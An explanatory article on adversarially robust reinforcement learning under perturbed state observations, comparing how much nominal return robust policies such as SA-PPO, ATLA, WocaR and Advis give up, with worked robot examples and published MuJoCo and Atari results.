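# Conservatism and lost nominal return in adversarially robust control policies

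## What does it mean for a control policy to be robust to worst-case observations?

A control policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers can write the rule by hand or obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts toward those that earn more reward. Policies learned this way are mostly neural networks, and they can fail badly even when the errors in their input are no larger than ordinary sensor noise. Adversarially robust training aims to produce policies that keep working under the most damaging errors within some limit. When the readings are correct, however, a robust policy often collects less reward than one designed without regard to errors, perhaps because it moves more slowly or passes up a profitable manoeuvre. Such a policy is called conservative because it gives up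 reward to avoid outcomes that are bad only if the observations are wrong. Researchers still disagree about how large this loss is and whether it is avoidable.

### The model, with and without an adversary

For example, a delivery robot might drive down a warehouse aisle, steering by a position sensor. It takes a reading and sets its speed and steering angle ten times a second. It earns reward for every metre of progress and receives a large penalty for hitting the shelving.

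The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (here the robot's position and speed), a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of transitioning to each next state, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is its total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

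Two functions measure how good a policy $\pi$ is. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. When the robot is 30 cm from the shelving, comparing $Q$ for "steer left" and "hold straight" shows which has the higher expected return over the rest of the run, rather than over the next tenth of a second.

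The ordinary MDP takes it for granted that the policy receives the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, dropped that assumption and defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds an adversary, which is a function $\nu$ from states to states, and a set $B(s)$ of the reports that the adversary may make when the true state is $s$. A single step then runs like this:

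1. The robot is in the true state $s$.
2. The adversary replaces $s$ with a reported state $\nu(s)$, chosen from $B(s)$.
3. The policy draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$.
4. The world moves to a next state drawn from $p(\cdot|s,a)$, with the true $s$ in it.

If the robot is 30 cm from the shelving but the reported distance is 40 cm, the robot steers as it would at 40 cm, even though the shelving is still 30 cm away. A policy acting on such reports is usually written $\pi\circ\nu$.

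For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary, $\underline{V}$, satisfies a recursive equation:

$$\underline{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \underline{V}(s')\right]$$

The false report $\hat{s}$ appears only as the policy's input. Because $\underline{V}$ also appears on the right-hand side, the worst report can be one that does no immediate harm but leaves the robot in a state where the next false report will cause a crash.

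Nearly all experiments take $B(s)$ to be an $L_\infty$ ball, so the adversary can shift every coordinate of the state by up to a budget $\varepsilon$. Experimenters typically rescale the coordinates first, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ usually means a twentieth of a standard deviation and doesn't translate directly into centimetres. Using one budget for every coordinate is convenient but fairly crude. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, took a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one coordinate at a time. An error of 0.2 in the height of the torso cut the return from 3,548 to 2,169, while the same error in the torso's angle had no noticeable effect. The same budget can therefore be negligible for one sensor and crippling for another, and a budget that suits one robot is a poor guide to what suits another.

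### What the adversary cannot touch

"Robust reinforcement learning" also refers to two related problems, robustness to perturbed actions and robustness to perturbed dynamics. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) write all three as one max-min problem and vary only what the adversary controls. Under action perturbation, a robot's position reading is correct, but when it commands a turn of five degrees, the wheels turn seven. Under perturbed dynamics, the reading and the wheels are both accurate, but the floor is more slippery than it was in training. Observation perturbation is the only one of the three in which the policy acts on false information about an unchanged environment. A policy that copes with a slippery floor may still fail when its readings are wrong, so results for one problem don't automatically carry over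 to another.

Ordinary sensor noise is usually modeled with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where each state produces observations with fixed probabilities and the policy is judged by its average performance. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that an SA-MDP has no such fixed probabilities, because the distribution of observations depends on the adversary's strategy. Random noise will sometimes push the robot toward the shelving and sometimes away from it, while the adversary can push it toward the shelving every time.

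### Two objectives

Standard training and robust training look for policies that solve different problems. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, set them side by side:

$$\text{standard:}\quad \max_\pi V^{\pi}(s) \qquad\qquad \text{robust:}\quad \max_\pi \min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

The standard problem is the robust one with the adversary switched off, $\nu(s)=s$. Since the adversary is always free to report the truth, no policy's worst-case value can exceed its ordinary value. Also, $V^\pi$ does not appear in the robust objective at all. Two policies with the same worst case tie, even if one of them earns twice as much when the sensor works. (A single policy that attains the robust maximum from every state does not always exist.)

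Nobody can solve the robust problem exactly for a neural network in a continuous environment. Most current methods build on two approximations introduced in 2020 and 2021.

### Smoothness regularisation

Before 2020, the obvious approach was to train the policy on attacked observations. In the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, this mostly made the policy perform much worse. On Hopper without attacks, a standard policy scored 3,168, while one trained with half its steps under attack scored 174.

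Their alternative starts from a bound. The difference between a policy's ordinary value and its value under the worst adversary is at most

$$\alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and $\alpha$ depends only on $\gamma$ and the largest reward. If a false report barely changes the robot's steering, it can't do much harm. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the original constant to be wrong and derived $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, for a version that averages the distance over the states the policy visits. At $\gamma=0.99$ the correction is only about 1%. The more serious trouble is the size of the constant. With rewards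 between −1 and 1 it comes to 20,000, while no two policies can differ in return by more than 200, so the bound is empty unless the average distance is below 0.01. It is better to treat it as a reason for trying the method than as a guarantee.

The method is to add a penalty for changes in action. In SA-PPO, the version for continuous actions, the base algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions that beat the policy's average more likely while limiting the size of each update. The policy outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ with a fixed spread $\Sigma$. Training repeats four operations:

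1. Run the current policy on correct readings and record the states it visits.
2. Estimate how much better or worse than average each action turned out.
3. For every visited state, search $B(s)$ for the reading $\hat{s}$ that moves the mean action furthest, as measured by $(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))$.
4. Update the policy on the usual PPO loss plus a weight $\kappa$ times the sum of those worst movements.

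The search in operation 3 can't use plain gradient ascent, which would never leave the true state because the gradient there is zero. SA-PPO therefore either adds noise to the gradient steps or computes an upper bound on the movement. It also raises the budget from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training.

SA-DQN applies the idea to discrete actions, such as the moves in an Atari game. There the network learns $Q$ directly and the policy takes the action with the highest value, $a^*(s)$. The penalty is

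$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

which stops pushing once the preferred action leads every rival by a margin $c$ throughout $B(s)$.

Either penalty makes the warehouse robot steer at 30 cm much as it would at 40 cm. The penalty term doesn't depend on reward, so it penalizes a change of steering that would prevent a crash as much as a pointless one.

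### Alternating training

Smoothness addresses a network's overreaction to small changes in input, but a policy can be fragile for another reason. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a small grid with a goal and some traps, using a lookup table as the policy instead of a neural network. The policy reached the goal easily when its readings were correct. An adversary that could report any neighbouring cell as the current location repeatedly made it enter a trap, because its route was unsafe when the location was uncertain.

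Their remedy, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the policy and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. When the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which the state is the true state, the action is the report sent to the robot, and the reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn a strong attack without access to the policy's internals. When the adversary is fixed, the robot faces a POMDP, because the reports it receives follow a fixed rule.

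ATLA alternates between training the robot's policy and training the adversary. It runs the robot on the current adversary's false readings and updates the policy with PPO. Then it holds the policy fixed, runs the two together again, and updates the adversary on the negated rewards. In the experiments, each got one update per round. The robot has to learn from the false readings it received; substituting the true states during its update gave worse results.

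The POMDP view also suggests giving the policy a memory. A robot that stores its last few position readings can detect that it could not have moved the reported distance in a tenth of a second. ATLA therefore also has a version with a recurrent network, which tended to be more robust than the memoryless one.

The smoothness penalty adds computation but no extra interaction with the environment. An Atari policy that took about 15 hours to train took 40 to 50 with SA-DQN. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that ATLA needs roughly twice as many interactions with the environment. They avoid this doubling by showing that the adversary's value function is the negative of the robot's, so the robot's $Q$ is enough to work out a near-worst observation.

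Current work still follows this division. Andam and colleagues sort the field into regularisation-based and attack-driven methods, and they prove that the 2020 penalty also appears in performance bounds for two later regularisers, Radial and WocaR-RL. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues examined policies trained with standard PPO, SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR.

### Putting numbers on the loss

Three quantities describe the trade-off between return and robustness. The *nominal return* of a policy, often called "natural" or "clean" return, is its return when observations are correct. The *worst-case return* is its return under the most damaging allowed perturbation. The *nominal loss* is the standard policy's nominal return minus the robust policy's, divided by the standard policy's.

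Suppose the warehouse robot has two policies, with these invented figures:

| | Standard policy | Robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal return | 1,000 | 800 |
| Worst-case return | 200 | 700 |
| Drop under attack | 80% | 12.5% |

The robust policy loses (1,000 − 800)/1,000, or 20%, of the nominal return and gains 500 points of worst-case return. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the readings are actually that bad. If the worst adversary were present in some share of the runs and absent from the rest, the robust policy would have the higher average return once that share passed two sevenths, about 29%.

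Nominal return is easy to measure by running the policy many times and averaging the scores. Worst-case return is much harder to measure because it is the minimum over every possible adversary, and an experimenter can try only some of them. The lowest score found is therefore an upper limit on the true worst case. In the 2020 experiments, a standard policy for the simulated walker Walker2d scored 4,620 without attacks. It stayed above 4,400 under random noise and two purpose-built attacks, so these tests alone would have suggested that it was robust. Another attack learned a new $Q$ function for the policy, then searched for readings that led to low-value actions, and reduced the score to 914. The learned adversaries of 2021 reduced scores further. The four-legged Ant, which had kept a small positive score under the older attacks, fell to −872 because it walked the wrong way.

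The damage an attack does also depends heavily on its settings. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 differently configured attackers against each method in each environment, where earlier papers had used 30, 50 or 216. Each set of attacks took about 1,382 processor-hours. On Walker2d, the return of their own policy with the plain smoothness penalty fell from 6,129 to 401, whereas the SA-PPO policy in the 2021 paper had kept 2,908 at the same budget. The two policies were trained separately, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference, but it is a reason not to treat old worst-case scores as facts about a method. Studies also differ in their budgets and metrics, as Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) complain in *RoAd-RL*, which makes comparison across papers harder still. Occasionally, robustness can be proved instead. For the Atari game Pong, the 2020 paper could certify that no allowed perturbation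 changed any action during its test runs, so none could have changed the return either. For most tasks, nobody can compute such a certificate.

The drop in return under attack, which Li and colleagues and others report as "robustness", can be misleading even when the attacks are strong. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the adversary may report any state as any other. The best ordinary policy has a return of 100 with correct observations and 0 under attack. A policy that flips a coin in every state ignores its observations, so its return is 50 in both cases. Its drop is therefore zero, even though it gets only half the return available without an attack.

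Trained policies can show the same pattern in a milder form. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the SA-PPO policy in the 2021 paper scored 3,632 without an attack and 3,028 under the strongest attack found, a drop of 17%. A policy that combined ATLA, memory and a smoothness penalty fell from 6,157 to 4,806, a drop of 22%. SA-PPO is more robust by relative drop, but it scores lower than the combined policy both with and without the attack. The standard policy scored 7,117 without an attack, so the nominal loss is 49% for SA-PPO and 13% for the combined policy.

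## Why would a policy trained for the worst case become cautious?

An adversary that can shift a reading makes nearby states look alike. If the warehouse robot reads 40 cm and the error may be up to 10 cm, the shelving could be anywhere from 30 to 50 cm away, and the robot has to choose one action for all of those distances. Full speed may be best at 40 cm but disastrous at 30 cm. A policy trained for the worst case needs an action that is tolerable at both, so the robot slows down even when the shelving is 40 cm away.

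Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a rule for choosing actions:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{s\in B(\hat{s})} Q(s,a)$$

For each action, the controller finds the lowest value across all states consistent with the reading $\hat{s}$. It then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

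The rule can guard against states that differ from the true state by more than the maximum sensor error. Sun and Zheng (2024) use the same rule in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* and point out that the imagined worst state may lie $2\varepsilon$ from the true one. If the sensor is never wrong by more than 10 cm and the shelving is 50 cm away, the adversary can report 40 cm. The robot then prepares for 30 cm, so it drives as if the shelving were 20 cm nearer than it is.

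Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on how far such a policy's value under attack can fall below the best value without attacks. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but like the one behind the smoothness penalty, it's far too loose to predict a loss when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The proof also requires rewards and transitions to change gradually from one state to the next, but many tasks have boundaries where they change abruptly.

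### A bridge and a detour

In an invented example, a robot has to get to the other side of a ravine. It can take a bridge that extends 0.5 m to either side of its centre line, or a detour over open ground. Crossing the bridge returns 10, falling returns −10, and the detour returns 7 whatever the robot's position sensor reads. On the bridge, the robot steers to keep its reported position on the centre line, but the sensor may have a constant offset of up to $\varepsilon$. If it reads 0.2 m too far left, the robot drives 0.2 m right of centre.

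With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ m, the worst offset leaves the robot 0.2 m from the edge. Crossing returns 10 under every allowed offset, so the same route is best under both the standard and robust objectives, and training for the worst case loses no nominal return. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. If the adversary can only swap states that have the same best action, the policy with the highest ordinary return is also the best one under attack. That condition holds here because driving straight ahead works from every position within 0.3 m of the centre. They argue that states where the condition fails make up a very small part of most complex tasks. But the robot may still encounter such states on every trip if they lie on a bridge it has to cross, even if the bridge is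 a very small part of the map.

With $\varepsilon = 0.8$ m, the adversary can choose an offset of 0.6 m and send the robot over the edge. The worst-case return of crossing drops to −10, so the detour is the worst-case optimum. When the sensor is correct, the detour earns 7 points instead of 10, a nominal loss of 30%. This loss is zero for any budget below 0.5 m and jumps to 30% for any budget above it.

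Taking the safer route doesn't always lower the nominal return. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, shows a robot with two routes home that are equally good without an attack. One passes so close to a bomb that a small error can make the robot hit it, so the other is better under attack. The bridge would be the same kind of case if the detour returned 10.

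As with the two warehouse policies, whether the detour is worth the 30% loss in return depends on how often attacks happen. If they occur in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and each one makes the crossing robot fall, crossing returns $10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$ on average. The detour is better only when $p$ exceeds 0.15. The worst-case objective doesn't include $p$, so a policy trained on it takes the detour even if one episode in a thousand is under attack and crossing would average 9.98. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) criticize game-theoretic methods for assuming that an adversary is always present. If strong attacks are comparatively rare in practice, as Li and colleagues believe, many robust policies give up return for protection they seldom need.

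### No way round, and a way to check

Without the detour, the robot can only cross or refuse to move, and refusing returns 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$ m, refusing is the worst-case optimum, because crossing returns −10 in the worst case. The nominal loss is 100%, although crossing has the higher average return as long as $p$ is below 0.5. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) also use a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that training fails when the crossing is mandatory, unless the attacks leave some way to recover.

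Everett and colleagues produced something close to this refusal in a simulation of a robot avoiding another moving agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 for never arriving. They kept the readings accurate and raised only the error the controller assumed in the other agent's position. As the assumed error grew, the robot kept farther from the other agent, and at 2.0 it ran away and never reached its goal.

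The reward scheme explains part of this, since the robot gets a higher reward for running away than for colliding. The manoeuvres also took the robot into situations unlike its training data, where its value estimates were unreliable. The controller used a guaranteed lower bound in place of the true worst-case value, and that bound became looser as the assumed error grew. A loose bound makes the controller guard against outcomes that no allowed error could cause. In one case, the lowest value the researchers found by sampling was 0.3, while the bound was 0.16.

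Like the coin-flipping policy, a trained policy can cope with unreliable observations by ignoring them. In Sun and Zheng's tests on the Atari game Freeway, a policy trained with the WocaR method for large perturbations moved forward all the time, whatever was on the screen. It scored about 21.6 under each of three attacks. A standard policy scored 34 without an attack and 0 under all three.

Information can remove the need for caution. With the detour available again, suppose the robot can run a trusted check that reduces its return by 0.2 and shows whether the sensor is correct, though not how large any offset is. If the sensor passes, the robot crosses and gets 9.8. If it fails, the robot takes the detour and gets 6.8.

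| | Sensor correct | Worst offset, ε = 0.8 m | Average at attack rate p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 10 | −10 | 10 − 20p |
| Take the detour | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Check first | 9.8 | 6.8 | 9.8 − 3p |

Checking has the highest average return for any $p$ between about 1% and 93%. A strict worst-case policy still skips the check, because the worst-case return is 6.8 with it and 7 without it. The policy is already designed for a faulty sensor, and in that case the check only lowers the return by 0.2. If the check also revealed the size of the offset, the robot could correct for it and cross whether or not the sensor was faulty. The worst-case return would then be 9.8, so the same policy would include the check.

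*Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* (Krale, Simão and colleagues, 2023) shows this effect in a related model, where the agent is uncertain about how the world changes and can accept a penalty to measure its state exactly. The motivating case is a drone in a windy corridor that can get its position from a motion-capture system. In one small example, the agent moves to either a lucky or an unlucky state. If the unlucky state could have a probability of 1, the robust agent assumes it is there and does not measure. If the maximum probability is any lower, it measures, so more uncertainty leads to less measuring in this example.

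Their remedy, measurement leniency, still chooses movements for the worst case but uses a less pessimistic model to decide when to measure. They prove a bound on the return lost this way. On the bridge, it would lower the worst-case return from 7 to 6.8 and raise the nominal return from 7 to 9.8.

Memory can reduce the number of states that the worst-case rule has to cover. Sun and Zheng's controller keeps a set of possible true states. After each action, it works out which states the robot could have reached from that set, then discards those too far from the new reading. They tested this on a continuous grid with gold to find and a bomb to avoid. Under a strong attack, the worst-case rule alone averaged −71, memory alone 46, and the two together 176. These averages cover only ten episodes, and the version without memory used a policy trained with it, which may have put that version at a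 disadvantage. Kaplowitz and colleagues also argue that a policy with memory can achieve a higher return than any memoryless one by detecting patterns in the adversary's reports.

The constant offset on the bridge is hard to detect using memory. If the robot moves 10 cm, its reported position also moves 10 cm, so the readings stay consistent with one another. Unless the robot has its exact starting position, it can't detect the error from its history.

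### Three things called conservatism

Researchers call policies conservative for at least three different reasons, and nominal return alone doesn't separate them. Imagine three robots that all take the detour, so each has a nominal loss of 30%:

| Reason for the detour | Largest real offset | Budget in training | Crossing under the worst real offset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer to a pessimistic question | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | −10 |
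| Oversized budget | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 10 |
| Training failure | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 10 |

If the sensor really can be wrong by 0.8 m, the detour is the best route for the worst case. The loss in nominal return should then come with a gain under attack, and here the policy gives up 3 points to gain 17 in the worst case. Longer training or a better algorithm should not change the route. As the budget grows, nominal return should hold steady, then fall once the errors are large enough to confuse states that need different actions. The designer can recover the 3 points only by changing the objective, for example to account for how rare attacks are, or by giving the robot better information.

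Everett and colleagues tested the effect of an oversized budget in Pong by varying the assumed error and the real error separately. The adversary drew the ball up to 7 pixels below its true position, and the researchers played 50 games for each combination of real and assumed shift. For a given real shift, the score generally rose with the assumed shift, peaked when the two roughly matched, and then fell. The researchers added the worst-case rule to a policy that was already trained, so a failure of robust training can't explain the fall. In the bridge example, cutting the budget from 0.8 m to 0.3 m would raise the nominal return from 7 to 10 without making any real error more dangerous.

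Choosing the right budget requires evidence about the sensor. Everett and colleagues suggest doubling the standard deviation of the error given in the datasheet, which covers about 95% of normally distributed errors. They also set a separate budget for each input, so that one poor sensor doesn't make the controller allow for large errors in the good ones.

Even a budget based on a datasheet can be too cautious if the errors are random. Suppose the bridge robot's offset is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Doubling that gives a budget of 0.6 m, so the worst-case policy takes the detour. But the offset exceeds 0.5 m on only about 10% of trips, and crossing would average 8.1. Everett and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they balanced a simulated pole on a cart. Under uniform random noise, the best assumed error was smaller than the noise's actual range. A datasheet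 is also little help against a deliberate attacker, who can exceed the sensor's normal error.

In a training failure, the budget is right and a better robust policy exists, but the algorithm doesn't find it. Li and colleagues describe training that gets stuck at robust policies with low returns. The clearest evidence of such a failure is another policy that scores higher both with and without attacks at the same budget. The 2021 HalfCheetah results fit this pattern, because the policy combining ATLA, memory and a smoothness penalty beat SA-PPO on both scores. SA-PPO's robustness evidently didn't require so large a nominal loss. But the comparison doesn't prove that SA-PPO's training got stuck, because the combined policy had memory and SA-PPO may have been close to the best a memoryless policy can do.

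## How much nominal return is lost in simulated tasks?

In published results, some robust policies lose more than two thirds of the nominal return, while others score higher than the standard policy. The most direct comparison is in Li and colleagues' paper on the tension between optimality and robustness. They trained policies for four robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in most experiments in this field: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. All four earn reward mainly by moving forward. The budget was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

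Every policy then faced six attacks. One added random noise, and another searched for the reading that changed the action most. Two used a Q function to find readings that led to low-value actions. The last two, SA-RL and PA-AD, trained an adversary by reinforcement learning. SA-RL is the learned adversary from the 2021 ATLA paper, and PA-AD picks a harmful action and then computes a reading that pushes the policy toward it. The worst-case return is the lowest score among the six. Because results vary a lot between training runs, Li and colleagues trained 17 policies with each existing method and reported the median.

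Plain worst-case training optimises only the robust objective. The study also includes three regularised methods built on PPO. SA-PPO adds the smoothness penalty. RADIAL trains on a pessimistic version of PPO's loss, computed as if false readings made good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the budget allows. WocaR trains a second network to estimate worst-case values, favours actions with high estimates, and adds its own smoothness penalty.

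The percentages below are nominal losses relative to PPO, so a minus sign means that the robust policy scored higher.

| | PPO | Plain worst-case | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, nominal | 3,081 | 2,101 (32%) | 3,518 (−14%) | 3,254 (−6%) | 3,629 (−18%) |
| Hopper, worst case | 79 | 1,001 | 1,286 | 993 | 1,171 |
| Walker2d, nominal | 4,662 | 2,095 (55%) | 4,875 (−5%) | 2,531 (46%) | 4,226 (9%) |
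| Walker2d, worst case | 336 | 1,270 | 997 | 426 | 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah, nominal | 5,048 | 1,412 (72%) | 4,780 (5%) | 4,739 (6%) | 4,723 (6%) |
| HalfCheetah, worst case | −213 | 1,079 | 1,443 | 1,327 | 2,270 |
| Ant, nominal | 5,381 | 1,709 (68%) | 5,367 (0%) | 4,358 (19%) | 4,069 (24%) |
| Ant, worst case | −3,107 | 1,648 | 2,355 | 2,364 | 1,830 |

Plain worst-case training lost 57% of the nominal return on average. SA-PPO lost at most 5%, and on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant it also had the higher worst-case return. Plain training's larger loss therefore didn't make it more robust in those three tasks, and it failed to find a better policy that existed at the same budget. Li and colleagues blame the training process, and their own method, BARPO, lost no more than 7% on any of the four tasks.

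Walker2d is the exception, since plain training had the best worst-case return of the five methods there. Its worst-case return was 273 points higher than SA-PPO's, but its nominal return was 2,780 points lower. The worst-case advantage depends on a single attack, PA-AD, which cut SA-PPO's return to 997. None of the other five attacks got it below 2,775. Without PA-AD, SA-PPO's measured worst-case return would have been more than twice that of plain training.

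Results for RADIAL and WocaR varied by task. Both did well on Hopper and lost about 6% of nominal return on HalfCheetah, but on Ant RADIAL lost 19% and WocaR lost 24%. RADIAL did poorly on Walker2d, where it lost 46% and its worst-case return was only 90 points above that of a policy with no robust training.

### Robust policies that scored higher

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues had already reported gains like those on Hopper. The smoothness penalty raised the nominal return on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot whose state has 376 coordinates, from 5,271 to 6,624. They also added the penalty to DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that learns one fixed action for each state. In the version that computes an upper bound on the change in action, nominal return rose from 1,487 to 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d, but fell slightly on Hopper, from 3,302 to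 3,128. They concluded that a robust objective can help even when nobody attacks the policy, particularly in tasks with many state coordinates.

The standard DDPG policies were weak, though. PPO scores above 5,000 on Ant in recent studies, so a policy that scores 1,487 has learned the task badly, and anything that steadies training could improve it. Nominal loss compares a robust policy with a trained standard policy, which may be far from the best possible. A negative loss is a sign that standard training fell short of the return it could have reached.

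Results from 2025 support this reading. Nakanishi and colleagues added the smoothness penalty to both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. With PPO, the penalty raised the nominal return from 3,018 to 3,617 on Hopper and from 3,895 to 4,323 on Walker2d. With SAC, whose standard Walker2d policy already scored 5,866, the penalty made little difference. The return rose from 3,199 to 3,237 on Hopper and fell to 5,840 on Walker2d.

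That last result is also among the best evidence that a policy can become robust with almost no loss of nominal return. The penalised Walker2d policy lost 26 points, or 0.4%, while its worst-case return rose from 337 to 5,180. Nakanishi and colleagues also tested two versions of VALT, their method for avoiding ATLA's extra interactions with the environment. On Walker2d, one version lost 4% and the other gained slightly. Neither lost more than 4% on Hopper or Ant.

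### HalfCheetah and the strength of the baseline

The results on HalfCheetah were very different. The standard SAC policy scored 10,985, nearly twice as much as PPO. The four robust versions of SAC scored between 5,881 and 7,487, which is 32% to 46% less than standard SAC. The two VALT policies had by far the highest worst-case returns, 4,647 and 3,584, but also the largest nominal losses.

The same smoothness penalty has now produced very different losses on HalfCheetah, all at a budget of 0.15:

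| Experiment | Standard policy | With smoothness penalty | Nominal loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 ATLA paper, PPO | 7,117 | 3,632 | 49% |
| Li and colleagues, PPO | 5,048 | 4,780 | 5% |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, PPO | 5,917 | 5,613 | 5% |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, SAC | 10,985 | 6,350 | 42% |

The losses are small where the standard policy was slow to begin with. None of the robust policies in the table scored above 6,350, so much of the difference between 5% and 42% comes from the baseline. The penalised PPO policy of 2025 would have a loss of 49% instead of 5% if it were compared with the SAC policy from the same paper. A small nominal loss may therefore mean only that the standard algorithm never found the behaviour that robustness would have ruled out.

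SAC's high score seems to depend on accurate readings. Random noise within the budget lowered it from 10,985 to 6,411. This is consistent with a fast gait that needs precise information about the robot's state. If so, robustness would require giving up some nominal return. But 6,411 is still higher than the scores of three of the four robust policies under the same noise, so a designer who expects noisy sensors and no attacker would have little reason to choose any of those three.

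VALT's losses may also come from how its training data was collected. For HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues collected all the training experience with perturbed observations, although they found that an even mix of perturbed and correct observations generally worked well. On Ant, one version of VALT broke down when all its observations were perturbed, which they attributed to excessive pessimism. The training data can't explain the whole loss on HalfCheetah, because SAC with only the smoothness penalty also lost 42%.

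### Stronger attacks, more visible trade-offs

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares six robust methods but includes no standard policy, so its results cannot be used to calculate the nominal loss. They do show whether the policies that withstand attacks best also have low nominal returns.

Their own method, Advis, starts from the pessimistic action probabilities that RADIAL uses, written $\pi^{wc}$, and follows their effect through a whole run. For each recorded action, it divides the pessimistic probability by the probability with which the policy really chose that action. Multiplying these ratios gives a weight for the run $\tau$:

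$$\rho(\tau)=\prod_k \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi(a_k|s_k)} \qquad\qquad \hat{J}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

A run that false readings would have made more likely gets a weight above 1. The weighted average of the returns, $\hat{J}$, estimates the worst-case return from data collected during ordinary training. Advis then trains the policy either to raise this estimate or to narrow the gap between it and the nominal return. Because the weights are products of many ratios, they tend to grow very large or shrink to zero, so Advis uses shorter stretches of each run and other forms of the average that vary less.

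Advis had the highest worst-case return in all three tasks against more than 2,300 learned attackers. Its nominal return was 16% below the highest among the robust policies on HalfCheetah, 27% below on Hopper and 28% below on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR had the highest nominal returns of the six (5,666 and 6,403) and the lowest worst-case returns (−89 and 185). But low nominal return did not guarantee robustness, as RADIAL scored only 3,114 on Walker2d without an attack and fell to 543 with one.

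SA-PPO's tradeoff between robustness and nominal return looks less favorable under this heavier testing. On Walker2d, its return fell from 6,129 to 401, as described earlier. On HalfCheetah it did much better, keeping 3,796 of 4,903, close to the 4,111 that Advis kept. In some tasks, methods that seem to provide robustness without losing nominal return may not yet have been tested against a strong enough attack.

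### Atari games and score ceilings

SA-DQN, the discrete-action version of the smoothness penalty, lost little nominal return in the 2020 Atari experiments. When Zhang and colleagues trained it by searching for the worst image, it scored 21 on Pong, the same as the standard policy. It scored 33.9 on Freeway, compared with 34.0 for the standard policy, and 1,245 on BankHeist, compared with 1,308, a loss of 5%. Under attack on BankHeist, the standard policy's score fell to 56, while SA-DQN scored 1,006.

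A Pong score of 21 means the policy won every point, so no policy can do better. The robust policy would score the same even if it took longer over each rally or reached the ball with less time to spare. Freeway may have a similar ceiling, because the standard score hardly varied from one game to the next. The pendulum task that Zhang and colleagues used with DDPG has the same problem, as the standard and robust policies all scored exactly 1,000.

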